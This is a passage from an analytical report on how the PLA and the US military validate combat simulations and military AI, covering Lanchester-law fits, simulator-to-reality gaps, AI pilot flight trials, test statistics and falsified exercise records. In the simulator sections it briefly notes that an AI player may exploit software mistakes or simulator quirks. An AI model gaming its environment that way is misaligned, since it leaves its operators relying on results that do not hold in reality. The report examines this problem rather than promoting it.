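This happened largely because nobody has daily figures for the Japanese. Historians know roughly how many there were at the start and that almost none were left at the end, so an equation could be wrong about their numbers on every day in between without its measured fit getting any worse. *Some Comments on Engel's "A Verification of Lanchester's Law"* (Samz, 1972) also got a close fit from revised data.

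Engel also calculated the rates from the losses in the battle itself, so the test showed that the square law could describe Iwo Jima afterward, not that it could have predicted the result. To predict it, American planners would have needed to know the rate of 0.054 before the landing, and they had underestimated how rough much of the island was. When Stymfal calculated the rate for each day, it varied a great deal, although Lanchester had assumed it was constant.

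Iwo Jima should have been an easy case for the square law, for reasons that apply to very few battles. Stymfal points out that it was a continuous fight to the death in which the Americans attacked and the Japanese defended throughout, with no decisive flanking moves.

### The Ardennes, Seoul and Kursk

Records of daily losses on both sides exist for two larger Second World War campaigns, Germany's offensive in the Ardennes in the winter of 1944 to 1945 and the tank battle around Kursk in the Soviet Union in 1943. Researchers have disagreed about which equations best fit these records. Bracken found in 1995 that the linear law fit the Ardennes data. *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (Fricker, 1998) used data from the whole campaign, added air sorties and found that neither the linear nor the square law fit.

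Lucas and Turkes (2004), in *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, explain the disagreement. Many versions of the equations fit these battles about equally well, so small differences in method can change which fits best. None of the basic laws fits particularly well, nor does any version with constant rates. They conclude that it does not matter which basic law an analyst uses, because the right rates will give about the same result in each. That is true when the battle is over and the analyst can fit the rates to what happened. A planner has to choose the rates before the battle, and in the example above the choice between the square and linear laws then decided who won.

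Hartley and Helmbold (1995) found a similar result for the fighting from Inchon to Seoul in the Korean War. A single square law did not fit the data, but three consecutive ones did, with new rates every six or seven days. A model with constant casualties within each period, regardless of the size of the armies, fit just as well.

MacKay concludes from the variety of these fits that such models are "of little use in advance prediction" of a particular battle. He suggests that the fits are poor because the equations describe constant slaughter without tactics, and an army in that situation is unlikely to keep accurate daily records. Where good records exist, they probably describe a series of small, separate engagements.

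Researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology have recently joined this work. In *The Least Action-Augmented Lanchester Model*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a new version of the square law on Iwo Jima and Kursk, using a US Marine Corps history and a US Army database. Their test was more realistic than Engel's because they predicted each day's strength from the days before it. They also scored the predictions on daily losses, which are harder to predict than an army's total strength because they vary more from day to day. An R² below zero on this test means that a model did worse than guessing the average loss every day.

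The ordinary square law scored below zero in all six tests on Kursk, and almost −10 in one of them. The new model scored above 0.98 for German losses but only 0.24 to 0.37 for Soviet losses. In its simplest form, its equation amounts to assuming that an army will lose the same percentage of its strength tomorrow as it lost today, and it uses no information about the enemy. A supply officer could use such a forecast during a campaign, but it cannot help anyone decide whether to start one, because it has to be based on real losses.

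The study also shows that a military without recent wars can test its models of land combat against past battles, since Chinese researchers have the same access to the Kursk records as American researchers.

### The base of sand

The United States has fought many wars but has seldom used them to check its combat models. The Dupuy Institute's *Other Validation Data Bases* (2019) counts only three major historical validations done without the institute's involvement. They compared one model with the French campaign of 1940, another with the fighting on the Golan Heights in 1973, and a pair of simulators with the Battle of 73 Easting. The article's writer had never seen a report on the French test and suspected that none existed.

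The Dupuy Institute's *The Use of the Two Campaign Data Bases* (2019) adds that the US Army tested a campaign model called CEM but no longer uses it. Researchers had used the Kursk database only to test Lanchester's equations, not to validate a model. The institute has its own combat model and promotes historical testing, so it has reason to stress that others neglect such testing. But people who built models for the US government had reached much the same conclusion decades earlier.

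In December 1989 a small group of scientists from RAND and two American national laboratories met to discuss the state of combat modeling. In the resulting paper, *The Base of Sand Problem*, Davis and Blumenthal (1991) called the Defense Department's approach to models "fatally flawed". The department spent heavily on computers, networks and graphics, and very little on checking whether the assumptions about combat were right. Military organizations often accepted a new model because it gave the same answers as the old one but faster, or because it agreed with the impressions of the most senior officer.

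Officers were learning false lessons from these models. Some wargames averaged the terrain over large areas, so players learned that they could not cross ground that a real army could. Others underrated surprise and fast movement, so players learned that an attack fails without a big advantage in numbers. Many theater-level games limited Soviet units to speeds that Western officers thought reasonable, although Soviet doctrine called for faster attacks. An AI trained by self-play could learn all of these lessons. It may be especially prone to the last one, since its opponent is a copy of itself.

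The models also failed when officials needed them. In 1989 NATO wanted to know how few divisions could hold its front, and estimates ranged from 15 to 45. In November 1990, when the United States was considering an attack on Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most analysts' models dealt almost entirely with American forces on the defensive.

Davis and Blumenthal partly blamed complacency after decades without a big war. The United States had fought in Vietnam, but its models described a very different kind of war. They also found no relation between the outcomes of historical battles and the simple ratio of forces. Models that include terrain, preparation and training begin to explain the outcomes, but planners may not know the values of these factors in advance.

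Some checking has become more systematic over the past three decades. *Are Training Models and Simulations Credible?* (Hall and Turner, 2025) describes how a US Navy aviation office now validates training simulations through a process based on the risk of relying on each one. Such procedures help people use the available evidence but do not create evidence about a kind of war that nobody has fought.

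American modelers had far more evidence from war than the PLA has, yet they still built their models on weak foundations. This weakens the claim that the PLA is far behind because it has no recent war to validate its models with. It also weakens the hope that a simulator can be validated without a war.

### Better players in unchecked simulators

Recent research has done more to improve the AI that plays in simulators than to check the simulators. In December 2025, *A Hierarchical Hybrid AI Approach* reported that programs trained by trial and error had not yet surpassed people or hand-written programs in combat simulations. Prophet's victories in Chinese contests suggest that this was already untrue of simpler wargames, and AI has advanced quickly since. But a stronger player does not make the simulator more accurate, and may be better at finding moves that work only because of a mistake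 in the software.

Engineers use the term "simulation-to-reality gap" for the drop in performance when a system moves from a simulator to real conditions. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026) warns that an agent may do very well in a simulator by learning its quirks, then behave poorly and unpredictably outside it. In a war simulator, for example, an AI might learn that enemy ships never reload and plan every attack around that.

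Computer networks are much easier to simulate than wars because engineers can run copies of the real machines and software. Even so, the gap between simulation and reality depends heavily on how realistic the simulated users and attackers are. A war simulator also has to imitate human opponents, and its builders cannot copy the battlefield.

Other projects use a simulator to check plans that AI has written. *IFPV* (2026) criticizes studies that let language models take part in a wargame or judge it without a detailed simulation behind them. Its own system tests each plan in a simulator that calculates movement, weapon range, random hits, the effect of being under fire, and damage, while a program playing the enemy reacts. This is better than asking a language model whether a plan sounds good. But the test doesn't check the simulator against a war, so the plan to attack will pass if the simulator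 sets Blue's effectiveness at 1.5.

Fu Yanfang's team already uses a language model to write scenarios, and *A Review of Intelligent Generation of Combat Simulation Scenarios* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) discusses how others could do so. AI could then supply the situation, the plan and the enemy in a single simulated battle. People would still need outside evidence to tell whether the battle was realistic.

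### Asking experts

Liu and Yang (2019), of the PLA's Unit 92941 in the northeastern port of Huludao, write openly about this problem in *Research on Warfare Simulation System Credibility Evaluation*. They list "lacking of actual data" among the features that make a war simulation harder to evaluate than other simulations, and they recommend evaluating it throughout its construction and use instead of only at the end. This makes sense because an error is easier to find in one part of a model than in the outcome of a simulated campaign.

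The easiest method is to ask experts whether a simulation looks right. An experienced naval officer will notice a ship that turns too fast or a crew that reloads in half the time a real crew would need. Researchers who put language models into wargames depend on similar judgments. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), for instance, based its scenario and the available actions on military precedent and published advice for wargame designers.

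Experts are less useful for judging conditions that nobody has experienced. The PLA's reviewers can say how long a crew takes to reload in an exercise, but not how long it takes after two days of missile attacks. They may also share the simulator's mistakes. A panel that believes Blue's effectiveness is about 1.5 will find a simulator with that value realistic, even if it is wrong.

*Research on Requirements and Methods for Intelligent Assessment of Simulation Credibility* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), another Chinese review, describes dependence on experts as a growing limitation of the traditional methods and surveys ways to use AI instead. An AI can compare far more of a simulator's results with far more records than a panel of experts can. It would probably have caught some of the errors that Davis and Blumenthal described, such as the terrain that players wrongly thought impassable.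 But it can only use records that exist.

### Checking the parts

Engineers can check many parts of a simulator separately against measurements of real radars, ships and missiles. A military without a recent war is at the smallest disadvantage in these checks, because they require only equipment, money and care.

Checking a simulation's input data is a huge task, however. A combat simulation can need hundreds of thousands of separate figures for things such as weapon accuracy, sensors and movement, according to *Establishing Confidence in Combat Simulation Input Data*, by Shine, Murgatroyd and colleagues at the Australian and British defense ministries' science organizations. If 99.9 percent of 200,000 figures are right, 200 are still wrong. Most of these errors will not matter, but one of them may determine who wins the simulated battle.

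A simulator can also be wrong even if each of its parts seems accurate. Davis and Blumenthal found that detailed American models often predicted losses far higher than any army had ever suffered, even when they took their figures from more detailed models that the military had accepted. Small errors had built up as analysts combined the parts. A model based on weapon performance can also easily leave out how real soldiers take cover, hesitate and retreat.

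In that case historical evidence was enough to reveal the problem but not to provide the correct figures. Davis and Blumenthal therefore wanted modelers to use evidence at several levels, from individual weapons up to the losses of whole divisions. The PLA can do this for ground combat by using other countries' records. It can also measure many parts of a battle between modern fleets, but it has almost no evidence for checking a simulation of the whole battle.

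GAO's *DOD Simulations* (1987), from the office that audits the US government for Congress, takes a similarly broad view, listing 14 factors for judging whether a simulation is credible. They include the theory behind the model, its design, its data and how closely it matches the real world. A simulator could do well on most of these factors without a war, which would give a buyer good reason to prefer it to a careless one but would not show that it was accurate.

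### Comparing with exercises

An exercise tests many parts together. It can also produce a detailed record of both sides, which Iwo Jima lacked. Johnson (1989), a US Army major, compared the square law with mock battles at the National Training Center in California, where units fight a skilled opposing force and lasers replace live fire. The analysis pointed to an exponential law instead.

The PLA could check its simulations against its own exercises by comparing how quickly units move, how often they lose contact with each other, and how long commanders take to decide. These things depend on real people under some pressure, and simulators often get them wrong.

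The lasers that stand in for shells in an exercise do not frighten soldiers as real shells do, and the opposing force comes from the same army. A simulator may therefore match an exercise perfectly and still predict a war badly. If Chinese crews playing the enemy fight with an effectiveness of 1.5, that figure may be a poor estimate for Taiwanese or American crews.

In *Digital twin battlefield*, Xiong and Li (2025) argue that current combat simulations lag behind events and cannot update their physical models. They propose a "digital twin", similar to the parallel systems that other Chinese researchers have suggested, which could be corrected throughout a war using data from real fighting.

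Correcting a simulator during a war could be slow, and losses could be heavy in the meantime. Suppose an effectiveness of 1 in the Lanchester example means destroying 0.05 enemy units a day. On the first day, Red would lose 60 units if Blue's effectiveness was 1.5 and 68 if it was 1.7. Luck alone could easily cause a difference of eight. After five days, Red would have lost about 265 or 300 units, respectively. The evidence would then be reasonably clear, but Red would have already lost more than a quarter of its force in an attack it should not have begun.

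### Training across many values

Developers who do not know a parameter's true value can train the AI on a range of values. Suppose they vary Blue's effectiveness evenly between 1.2 and 1.8. An attack with 1,000 Red units then succeeds in about 60 percent of the simulated battles. If the AI can wait for 100 more units, it will learn to do so, because 1,100 units win at every value up to about 1.89. That plan works whether the true value is 1.5 or 1.7, so the developers do not need to know which is right.

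This is the most promising substitute, because the developers need to get only the range right, not the exact value. But the range is an estimate too. If the developers were sure that Blue's effectiveness lay between 1.2 and 1.5, every simulated attack would succeed and the AI would attack with 1,000 units as before. They could allow for error by raising the upper limit to 3, but Red would then need almost 1,400 units to win at every value. An AI trained to avoid any risk of defeat might rarely recommend an attack.

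Varying the simulation also covers only what the developers think to vary. Changing Blue's effectiveness, for example, doesn't prepare the AI for an enemy who splits Red's force in two. The developers could add that tactic to the simulation, along with different equations and rules for morale. An AI opponent might find other tactics on its own, but only ones that the simulator allows.

People can use the same runs to find out which estimates matter most. Davis and Blumenthal wanted commanders to treat models as "tools of exploration, not answer machines". In the example, exploration would give the break-even value of 1.56, which a staff can calculate without any combat data on Blue. The staff could then use exercises, intelligence and other countries' wars to estimate Blue's effectiveness. If they can only narrow it to between 1.3 and 1.9, they cannot use the simulator to decide whether to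 attack with 1,000 units, however well the AI plays.

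## Which military AI systems can be tested in peacetime

Many military AI systems do not have to predict who will win a battle. For example, a program that forecasts when a fighter's engine will need repair does not depend on the enemy's effectiveness, and an air force can check its forecasts every week in peacetime. The claim that China cannot validate military AI without a war is therefore true of only some systems, depending on how much of the necessary data only an enemy can supply.

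| System | Data it needs | What peace supplies | What only an enemy can supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics and maintenance | Records of wear, breakdowns and supplies used | Records from every flight, voyage and exercise | Battle damage, wartime rates of use, attacks on depots |
| Target recognition | Labeled images and signals of enemy equipment | Surveillance, and trials against a force's own vehicles, decoys and jammers | The camouflage, decoys and jamming the enemy has saved for war |
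| Autonomous flight and air combat | Measurements of how aircraft fly and fight | Test flights and mock dogfights | The tactics and weapons of pilots who are trying to kill |
| Decision support for commanders | Decisions and their results | Wargames, exercises, and checks on travel times and supplies | How the enemy reacts, and who wins |

### Engines and supplies

AI that predicts maintenance needs is the easiest kind to test in peacetime. A program uses an engine's temperature, vibration and hours of use to predict that a part is about to fail. Mechanics can then remove the part and check whether the prediction was right. If 30 fighters each fly three times a week, they produce almost 4,700 flight records a year. The PLA can collect such records as well as any other military, so its lack of combat since 1979 hardly matters for testing these systems.

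War would change some of the conditions, because aircraft would fly more often, crews would skip inspections, and shrapnel would damage parts that rarely wear out. An air force can reproduce the heavier flying by operating a few squadrons at wartime rates for a month. It can learn something about shrapnel damage by firing at old aircraft on a range, but it can't learn how often an enemy would hit its aircraft this way.

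Supply forecasts depend more on the enemy. Exercises show how much fuel a brigade burns per kilometer, but not how many kilometers it will have to drive or how long the defenders will hold out. A program could predict fuel use per kilometer correctly every time and still send far too little ammunition.

### Recognizing an enemy who is hiding

The PLA can photograph foreign warships and record their radars in peacetime. It can also use exercises to test AI programs against deception. Defense One's *To China's war planners, AI is just another thing to deceive* (2025) describes an exercise at the Zhurihe training base in which the blue force used AI-assisted targeting to attack the other side's artillery. The strikes seemed to succeed, but many of the targets were decoys, and firing at them revealed the blue force's positions. The blue force had lost more than half its fire units by the time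 the directors stopped the exercise.

This test was valuable because a trial against uncovered guns would not have revealed the weakness. Developers can add those decoys to the training data and test again, but Taiwanese or American troops may use different ones.

Jamming raises the same difficulty. The South China Morning Post reports a flight test in which AI helped a radar on an unidentified aircraft keep tracking its target under jamming. Zhang Jie, the project's lead scientist, wrote that tracking continuity rose from 70–80 percent to over 99 percent. But the researchers disclosed little data, and they could test only against jamming that China knows how to produce.

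PLA researchers use simulation when they cannot test against real equipment. The Star's *China’s red-eye AI just killed human pilots’ last hope to win* (2025) describes a program that predicts an F-15's next move from small movements of its rudder and elevators. China has no F-15s to fly against the program, so the team tested it on simulated flights, including one in which an F-15 released its weapons at low altitude and then climbed sharply.

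### An AI pilot leaves the simulator

Air combat offers the best public evidence of what happens when an AI moves from a simulator to the real world. In 2019 the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) began a program called Air Combat Evolution (ACE) to develop AI that could dogfight. In August 2020 the winner of a contest between several such AI systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.

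In December 2022 ACE moved its AI into the X-62A, a two-seat F-16 the US Air Force has modified so that software can fly it. A safety pilot sat on board, ready to take over. The opponents and weapons on these first flights were still simulated. DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports no major problems but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", without describing them.

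*Autonomy for the World*, by the developer Shield AI, describes an AI that fought millions of simulated dogfights a day. Before a real flight, the company expected it to win more than 90 percent of the simulated fights in which it attacked and to be shot down in fewer than 10 percent of those in which it defended. Even so, test pilots found that it closed in too aggressively when trying to fire its gun. They suggested a rule of thumb that ties closing speed to distance, which the engineers built into the training. Shield AI says precision and safety improved immediately but gives no figures.

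The ACE team made 21 test flights by September 2023 and changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software, according to *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024). By the end, the X-62A was fighting an F-16 flown by a human pilot. It began with defensive maneuvers and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to take over during the dogfights.

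*Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024) reported that the Pentagon did not tell DefenseScoop who had won the dogfights. Less than three weeks later, *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) reported that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots. Bill Gray, the test pilot school's chief test pilot, told Copp that "it's all guesswork" until you fly.

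### Flying and seeing

ACE tested the AI's flying much more thoroughly than its ability to find an opponent. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) explains that the X-62A's AI received the other aircraft's position and movements directly, as fewer than 100 numbers, instead of using sensors to locate it. In a war, radar warning receivers give false alarms, infrared cameras lose a target that blends into the sky, and the error in an aircraft's estimate of its own position may grow by 0.8 nautical miles every hour without GPS.

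An experiment with a small drone shows that flying and vision can be tested separately. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) describes an interceptor that learned in simulation to chase another aircraft. Its first real flights went badly because the target kept slipping out of the camera's view, and the researchers could not tell whether its flying or its vision was at fault. They then replaced the target with a virtual one whose position the software always knew. The interceptor hit it, which showed that the flying it had learned in simulation also worked in the air.

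The simulator had still left out some conditions of real flight. On earlier flights, the interceptor received 10 to 20 updates a second, although it had trained with 40 to 50. Simulated chases also ended when the interceptor reached the target, but the real aircraft kept flying and sometimes turned violently to find the target again.

An AI can also fight worse if it trains on an inaccurate model of its own aircraft. *BVR Sim* (2026) trained an AI only in a simulated F-16, then tested it in models of other fighters. Against the same rule-following opponent, it won 53 percent of 960 fights in the F-16 but only 22 percent in the F/A-18. It won 80 percent in the more capable F-22, but when researchers left the low-level controls set for an F-16, it lost or drew all 960 fights in that aircraft. Training in all five aircraft raised its win rate in the F/A-18 to 34 percent. An air force can find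 and fix errors like these in peacetime because it owns the aircraft and can measure how they fly.

The US Air Force has since begun testing the AI's use of sensors as well. In April 2026 the X-62A's AI used live data from an infrared sensor to intercept another aircraft, according to Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed with live sensors* reports 27 such intercepts over eight flights. Intercepting an aircraft is still easier than fighting one that is jamming the sensor.

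### Chinese flight trials

Chinese researchers published a flight trial of an AI pilot in February 2023. They had submitted the paper the previous October, so their AI flew before the X-62A's did. Yet Copp wrote in May 2024 that there was no indication China had found a way to test AI pilots outside a simulator.

The trial was much more modest, however. South China Morning Post's *AI pilot beats human in landmark real-life dogfight, Chinese military researchers report* describes a fight between two small drones, one flown by an onboard AI and the other by a person on the ground. The person attacked first, but the AI countered and got close behind. The person then dived to lure the AI into the ground, but the AI moved into position and waited for the other drone to pull up. The person also slowed suddenly to make the AI overshoot, without success. The team stopped the fight after about 90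 seconds because the person could not escape. The human pilot probably had a poorer view than from a cockpit, and the AI could use data from the ground as well as from its own sensors.

The team, from a PLA aerodynamics research center, said the fight proved the "engineering feasibility" of AI pilots. They also said the move from simulator to aircraft was difficult because a small aircraft can carry only a limited computer, the real environment is less predictable than a mathematical model, and a crash is expensive. Their leader, Professor Huang, later worked on *Autonomous decision-making in close-range game under imperfect information for unmanned aerial vehicles* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025), which is about close combat in which the AI lacks full information. Chinese researchers are therefore working on the weakness that Search saw in the X-62A.

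China now flies much larger drones. In November 2026 it publicized the first live-fire strike by the GJ-11, a stealthy combat drone, and showed it operating with J-16 and J-20 fighters, according to *China Lifts The Veil On Its GJ-11 Mysterious Dragon Stealth UCAV* (Newdick, 2026). *China’s FH-97A Loyal Wingman Drone Reappears As A Real Aircraft* (Newdick, 2026) reports that by early December there were also pictures of the FH-97A, a drone meant to accompany fighters, taking off in flight tests. Footage like this shows that the aircraft fly, but not how much of the flying AI does or how often the software fails.

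The United States has published far more about its trials than China has, which may make its lead look larger than it is. That lead does not come from combat experience. The Americans learned what was wrong with their AI pilots by flying a modified F-16 over California, and China could do the same with a modified J-10.

### What 300 successes would prove

How much successful trials prove depends first on how many there are. A program with a true failure rate of 1 percent would have about a 4.9 percent chance (0.99³⁰⁰) of passing 300 independent trials without a failure. If a program does pass all 300, testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 1 percent. When there are no failures, they can estimate this upper limit by dividing 3 by the number of trials.

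The published trials of AI pilots are much smaller. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) describes software that keeps the X-62A within safety limits even when a pilot deliberately tries to exceed them. In September 2024 the software passed all 14 test points. If those were independent, the failure rate could be as high as 19 percent. If the 27 infrared intercepts were independent and none of the attempts failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be between 10 and 11 percent. After a single success, such as the Chinese drone fight, the upper limit is 95 percent.

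Developers also cannot simply add up all their flights. The ACE team kept changing its software, so the program that flew in September 2023 was not the one that flew in December 2022. Each important change improves the program, but developers must then start counting flights again.

Even if one unchanged program passes 300 trials in a row, the result measures its reliability only under the conditions of those trials. Suppose an AI pilot fails whenever there is heavy jamming and never otherwise. If each trial has a 1 percent chance of including heavy jamming, the pilot will fail 1 percent of trials on average and has about a 5 percent chance of passing all 300. If 21 percent of engagements in a war include heavy jamming, it will fail in 21 percent of them.

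Statisticians measure how far apart two such sets of conditions are with the total variation distance. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sets give to any group of conditions. It runs from 0, when every condition is equally likely in both, to 1, when they have nothing in common. In the example it is 0.21 − 0.01, or 0.2. The distance limits how much worse a program can do in war:

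failure rate in war ≤ failure rate in tests + total variation distance

A distance of 0.2 means that some conditions become more common in war by a total of 20 percentage points, while others become rarer by the same amount. At worst, the program always fails in the conditions that become more common and never fails in those that become rarer. That adds 20 points to its failure rate, so a guarantee that it fails at most 1 percent of the time in peacetime weakens to at most 21 percent in war.

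This is a worst case, and a program that copes with jamming may fail no more often in war than in tests. But extra trials under the same conditions barely improve the guarantee. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the first term falls to 0.1 percent, and the total is still 20.1 percent.

Testers can do better by running separate trials for each condition. If the program passes 300 trials in clear air and another 300 under heavy jamming, the guarantee holds however often the enemy jams. The enemy could still do something the testers left out, and if that happened in a fifth of engagements, the guaranteed maximum failure rate would again be about 21 percent.

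Nobody can measure the distance without records from the war itself. The figure of 0.2 is only an illustration, and intelligence can inform an estimate of the real figure but not confirm it. An enemy would also try to increase the distance. If it discovered that heavy jamming defeats the AI pilot, it would jam every engagement it could, and the failure rate would approach 100 percent. Peacetime tests are much more informative for systems like maintenance programs, because engines do not change their behavior to defeat them.

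### Advice that gets only one trial

An air force can stage hundreds of mock dogfights in a year, but no country fights enough campaigns to test a commander's decision-support system in the same way. Even a war gives little evidence, because it happens only once. If a program gave the United States good advice on fighting Iran, that would not prove it could give good advice on fighting China.

Testers can still check much of what such a system does. They can count how many of the units mentioned in a set of reports it identifies, add a false report to see whether the system detects it, and reword a question to see whether the advice changes. They can also compare its estimates with what units do in exercises. In 1979 the PLA's planners might have learned from a trial march through similar hills that two divisions could not get around Cao Bang in 24 hours, but they could not have learned from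 any trial inside China how hard the Vietnamese militia would fight.

A program that gets the units, distances and supplies right may therefore be reliable for staff work but untested for strategy. The PLA wants AI for both, and a CSET study of its priorities finds interest in systems that process vast amounts of public information to support strategic decisions, where the enemy's reaction matters most. CSET thinks binding agreements between Washington and Beijing are unlikely, but that talks could help establish minimum technical standards for decision-support systems. Such standards could reasonably cover the checks on reports and supplies, but could not be used to certify a forecast of how Taiwan's government would respond to a blockade.

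### How China and the United States test

Chinese researchers complained before 2022 that China had no agreed standards for testing intelligent weapons. It has since written many AI standards, but the public ones are civilian. The *Guidelines for the Construction of a Comprehensive Standardization System* (2024), from the industry ministry (MIIT) and other agencies, set out how China should develop AI standards. *GB/T 45288.2-2025* (2025), a national standard from the State Administration for Market Regulation, covers how to test large AI models. China is also building centers that specialize in measuring AI performance, according to MLex's *China standardizes AI testing to push industry from scale to quality*.

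A PLA office that wants to buy a language model could use civilian standards to compare products, but those standards would be little help in deciding how much jamming a targeting program must withstand. The PLA keeps many of its own technical standards secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has set a requirement for this.

The PLA's test ranges are easier to observe. The US Army's *China Expanding Joint Forces Training Centers and OPFOR* (2026) describes Dingxin, an air force range in Gansu province used for large maneuvers and testing systems. The air force has expanded its blue force units, which play the enemy in exercises, there and at Cangzhou, and the Rocket Force has a unit that creates difficult electromagnetic conditions. Pilots are moving from scripted exercises to free-form mock combat against different types of aircraft, and have practiced against pilots from Pakistan, Thailand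 and the United Arab Emirates.

These are the right places to test AI, since an opponent that can act freely and heavy jamming produce conditions that a developer might not have included. However, the US Army's account is about training and does not show that the PLA runs AI trials there on any scale. Xi's July 2026 call for rigorous testing suggests that the leadership wants more of it. Defense One reports that units have recent guidance on how to collect, label and track their data. It also reports that the Chinese company RealAI sells software that automatically generates inputs meant to fool a model.

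American practice has similar elements. Defense One lists research programs on deceptive inputs and on backdoors hidden in models, along with Pentagon guidance to keep testing systems after they enter service. The Pentagon said the ACE flights took place "in advance of formal verification methods", meaning before engineers could prove mathematically that such an AI would obey its safety rules. The team instead used safety pilots and moved gradually from simulation to flight. AFRL, the US Air Force's research laboratory, says the X-62A's safety system lets engineers update an AI with data from one flight and fly it again within hours.

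The United States is increasing the number of aircraft it can use to test AI. DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI had flown a standard F-16 fitted with a control kit, one of a group of converted fighters. James Valpiani, who ran the program, said "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI would perform in the confusion of modern war.

AI that evades missiles can be only partly tested in peacetime. The Aviationist (2026) reports that Lockheed Martin trained an AI to dodge missiles in billions of simulated missions, and that student test pilots then flew it in the X-62A through more than 100 test points. The company says the AI's skill carried over well from simulation to flight, and it used the flight data to correct its simulator. But nobody fires live missiles at an aircraft with people on board. American engineers can measure exactly how the X-62A turns, but they have to estimate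 how the newest Chinese missiles perform, and Chinese engineers have the same problem with American missiles.

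## Whether the PLA's own exercise data are honest

In peacetime, the PLA can check an AI's estimates of Chinese units by comparing them with what those units do in exercises, but this works only if the units report honestly. In wartime, combat can also expose units that exaggerate their readiness. The PLA last fought in the 1980s, so a false exercise record can stay in its databases for years, and its AI developers have few better records to use.

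### From a report to a model

In August 2026 PLA Daily described how a battalion of the 73rd Group Army recorded the results of a live-fire assessment at sea. A staff officer typed every crew's scores into the "Military Training Information System", which showed that the battalion had met the standard in both subjects and could produce a training profile of each subunit with one click. Nothing in the article suggests that the scores were false, but any false scores would have made the profiles false too.

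From there, a false result could reach the leadership in four steps:

1. An officer reports a better result than the unit achieved, or leaves out a failure.
2. A staff officer enters the report in a database, where it looks like any other record.
3. Developers use the database to train a model or to set a rule in a simulator.
4. Commanders receive the model's estimate, which looks more objective than a claim from an officer with a career to protect.

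Chinese military newspapers provide good evidence for the first two steps and some for the third. In October, PLA Daily reported on an AI platform that trains telephone operators in the Information Support Force, which runs the PLA's networks. The unit keeps adding voice recordings and unusual cases to it from daily duty and exercises. But no public source documents the whole chain, in which a model trained on a false report misled a commander, so that danger is an inference.

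Even if every record in a database is true, missing records can bias a model trained on it. Suppose brigades hold 100 exercises under heavy jamming and lose contact with headquarters in 40 of them. If they report only half of those 40, the database will contain 80 exercises and 20 failures, and the model will estimate the risk of losing contact at 25 percent instead of 40.

The error grows when a plan depends on several units. If three brigades must all stay in contact and each succeeds or fails independently, the real chance of success is about 22 percent (0.6³), but the model would estimate about 42 percent (0.75³). A capable model might flag the records as suspiciously good, but it could not work out the true rate from them alone.

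In a war, commanders who expected to lose contact a quarter of the time would soon notice that it was happening more often. False reports can persist in combat, though. For years, American units in Vietnam often exaggerated how many of the enemy they had killed, but a unit's own failure is harder to hide after the enemy has taken its position.

### Cheating that the PLA has admitted

The most detailed recent case comes from a July 2026 PLA Daily account by Hu Yulong, who noticed loose soil while inspecting howitzer positions during practice for live firing. Several crews had already dug the pits that brace their guns against recoil and hidden them under a thin layer of earth. Squad leaders explained that the ground was hard and that digging early would save time in the assessment. After Hu objected, the crews dug their pits during the assessment and took ten-odd seconds longer than before.

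Other cases have come out over the past decade. CCAS's *CHINA-INTERNAL* relays a May 2015 report by the news outlet Duowei that Chinese state television had shown officers cheating in drills because they were fed up with losing. Rediff (2024) repeats a PLA Daily report of units holding "night exercises" around sunset. A program trained on the records of such an exercise would base its estimates of how soldiers perform in the dark on how they perform at dusk.

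Paperwork has similar problems. *Winning Reports, Losing Readiness* (Gill 2026), a brief for the Indian think tank CLAWS, cites a 2023 PLA Daily article about units that copied their year-end summaries from earlier years and chose award winners in advance instead of studying how people had performed. A language model processing several years of these summaries might identify the same few problems as recurring when staff had only pasted in the same text.

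Accurate scores can also misrepresent a unit. In October 2026 PLA Daily called for inspectors to look for units that cram before an assessment or pick their best people to take it. The scores may be correct for those soldiers on that day, but a planner who applies them to the whole unit in an ordinary week will expect too much.

The best account of why units hide failures comes from the People's Armed Police, which is separate from the PLA but also answers to the CMC. In an exercise in Zhejiang province, the blue force jammed the other side's communications for nearly 20 minutes and won. Li Hong, a company commander on the losing side, wrote down what had gone wrong and pinned it to a noticeboard. PLA Daily reported in August 2026 that soldiers said units used to handle such mistakes internally and did not report all of them to their superiors. Another company commander had hesitated for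 a day before recording a failure. Officers worried that their units would lose out on awards if failures were listed publicly, and some units had treated "zero problems" as an achievement.

Li's superiors extended the practice to every company in the detachment. In three months, the detachment's "defeat list" grew from six entries to 48, and it had crossed off 35 of them. The list probably grew because officers began to record failures they would once have kept quiet about, rather than because soldiers performed worse. This suggests that the earlier records left out many failures.

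These cases show that cheating happens and what forms it takes, but not how common it is. Most of the recent ones end with the unit correcting the problem, which is typical of stories in an official newspaper. Blasko (2019), a retired US Army officer, told a US congressional commission that the PLA's self-criticism had grown in scope and frequency under Xi, and that this cast doubt on its leaders' confidence that it could beat a modern enemy. His reading of the leaders' views is reasonable, but the increase in self-criticism is much weaker evidence of a trend in cheating, because stricter inspections would also produce more criticism. Jones and colleagues list falsified training certificates, maintenance books and proficiency reports among the ways corruption might weaken the PLA in a war.

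### The argument about filtered intelligence

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *AI Dependence and Political Blind Spots Undermine Beijing’s War Strategy* (March 2025) argues that Chinese intelligence officers are often reluctant to contradict their leaders' beliefs, so Xi may not know how ready the PLA really is. Because AI learns from data, the PLA's systems "may be operating on sanitized or incomplete battlefield information". If the PLA trains its planning tools on censored reports, China could enter a conflict over Taiwan overestimating its own strength.

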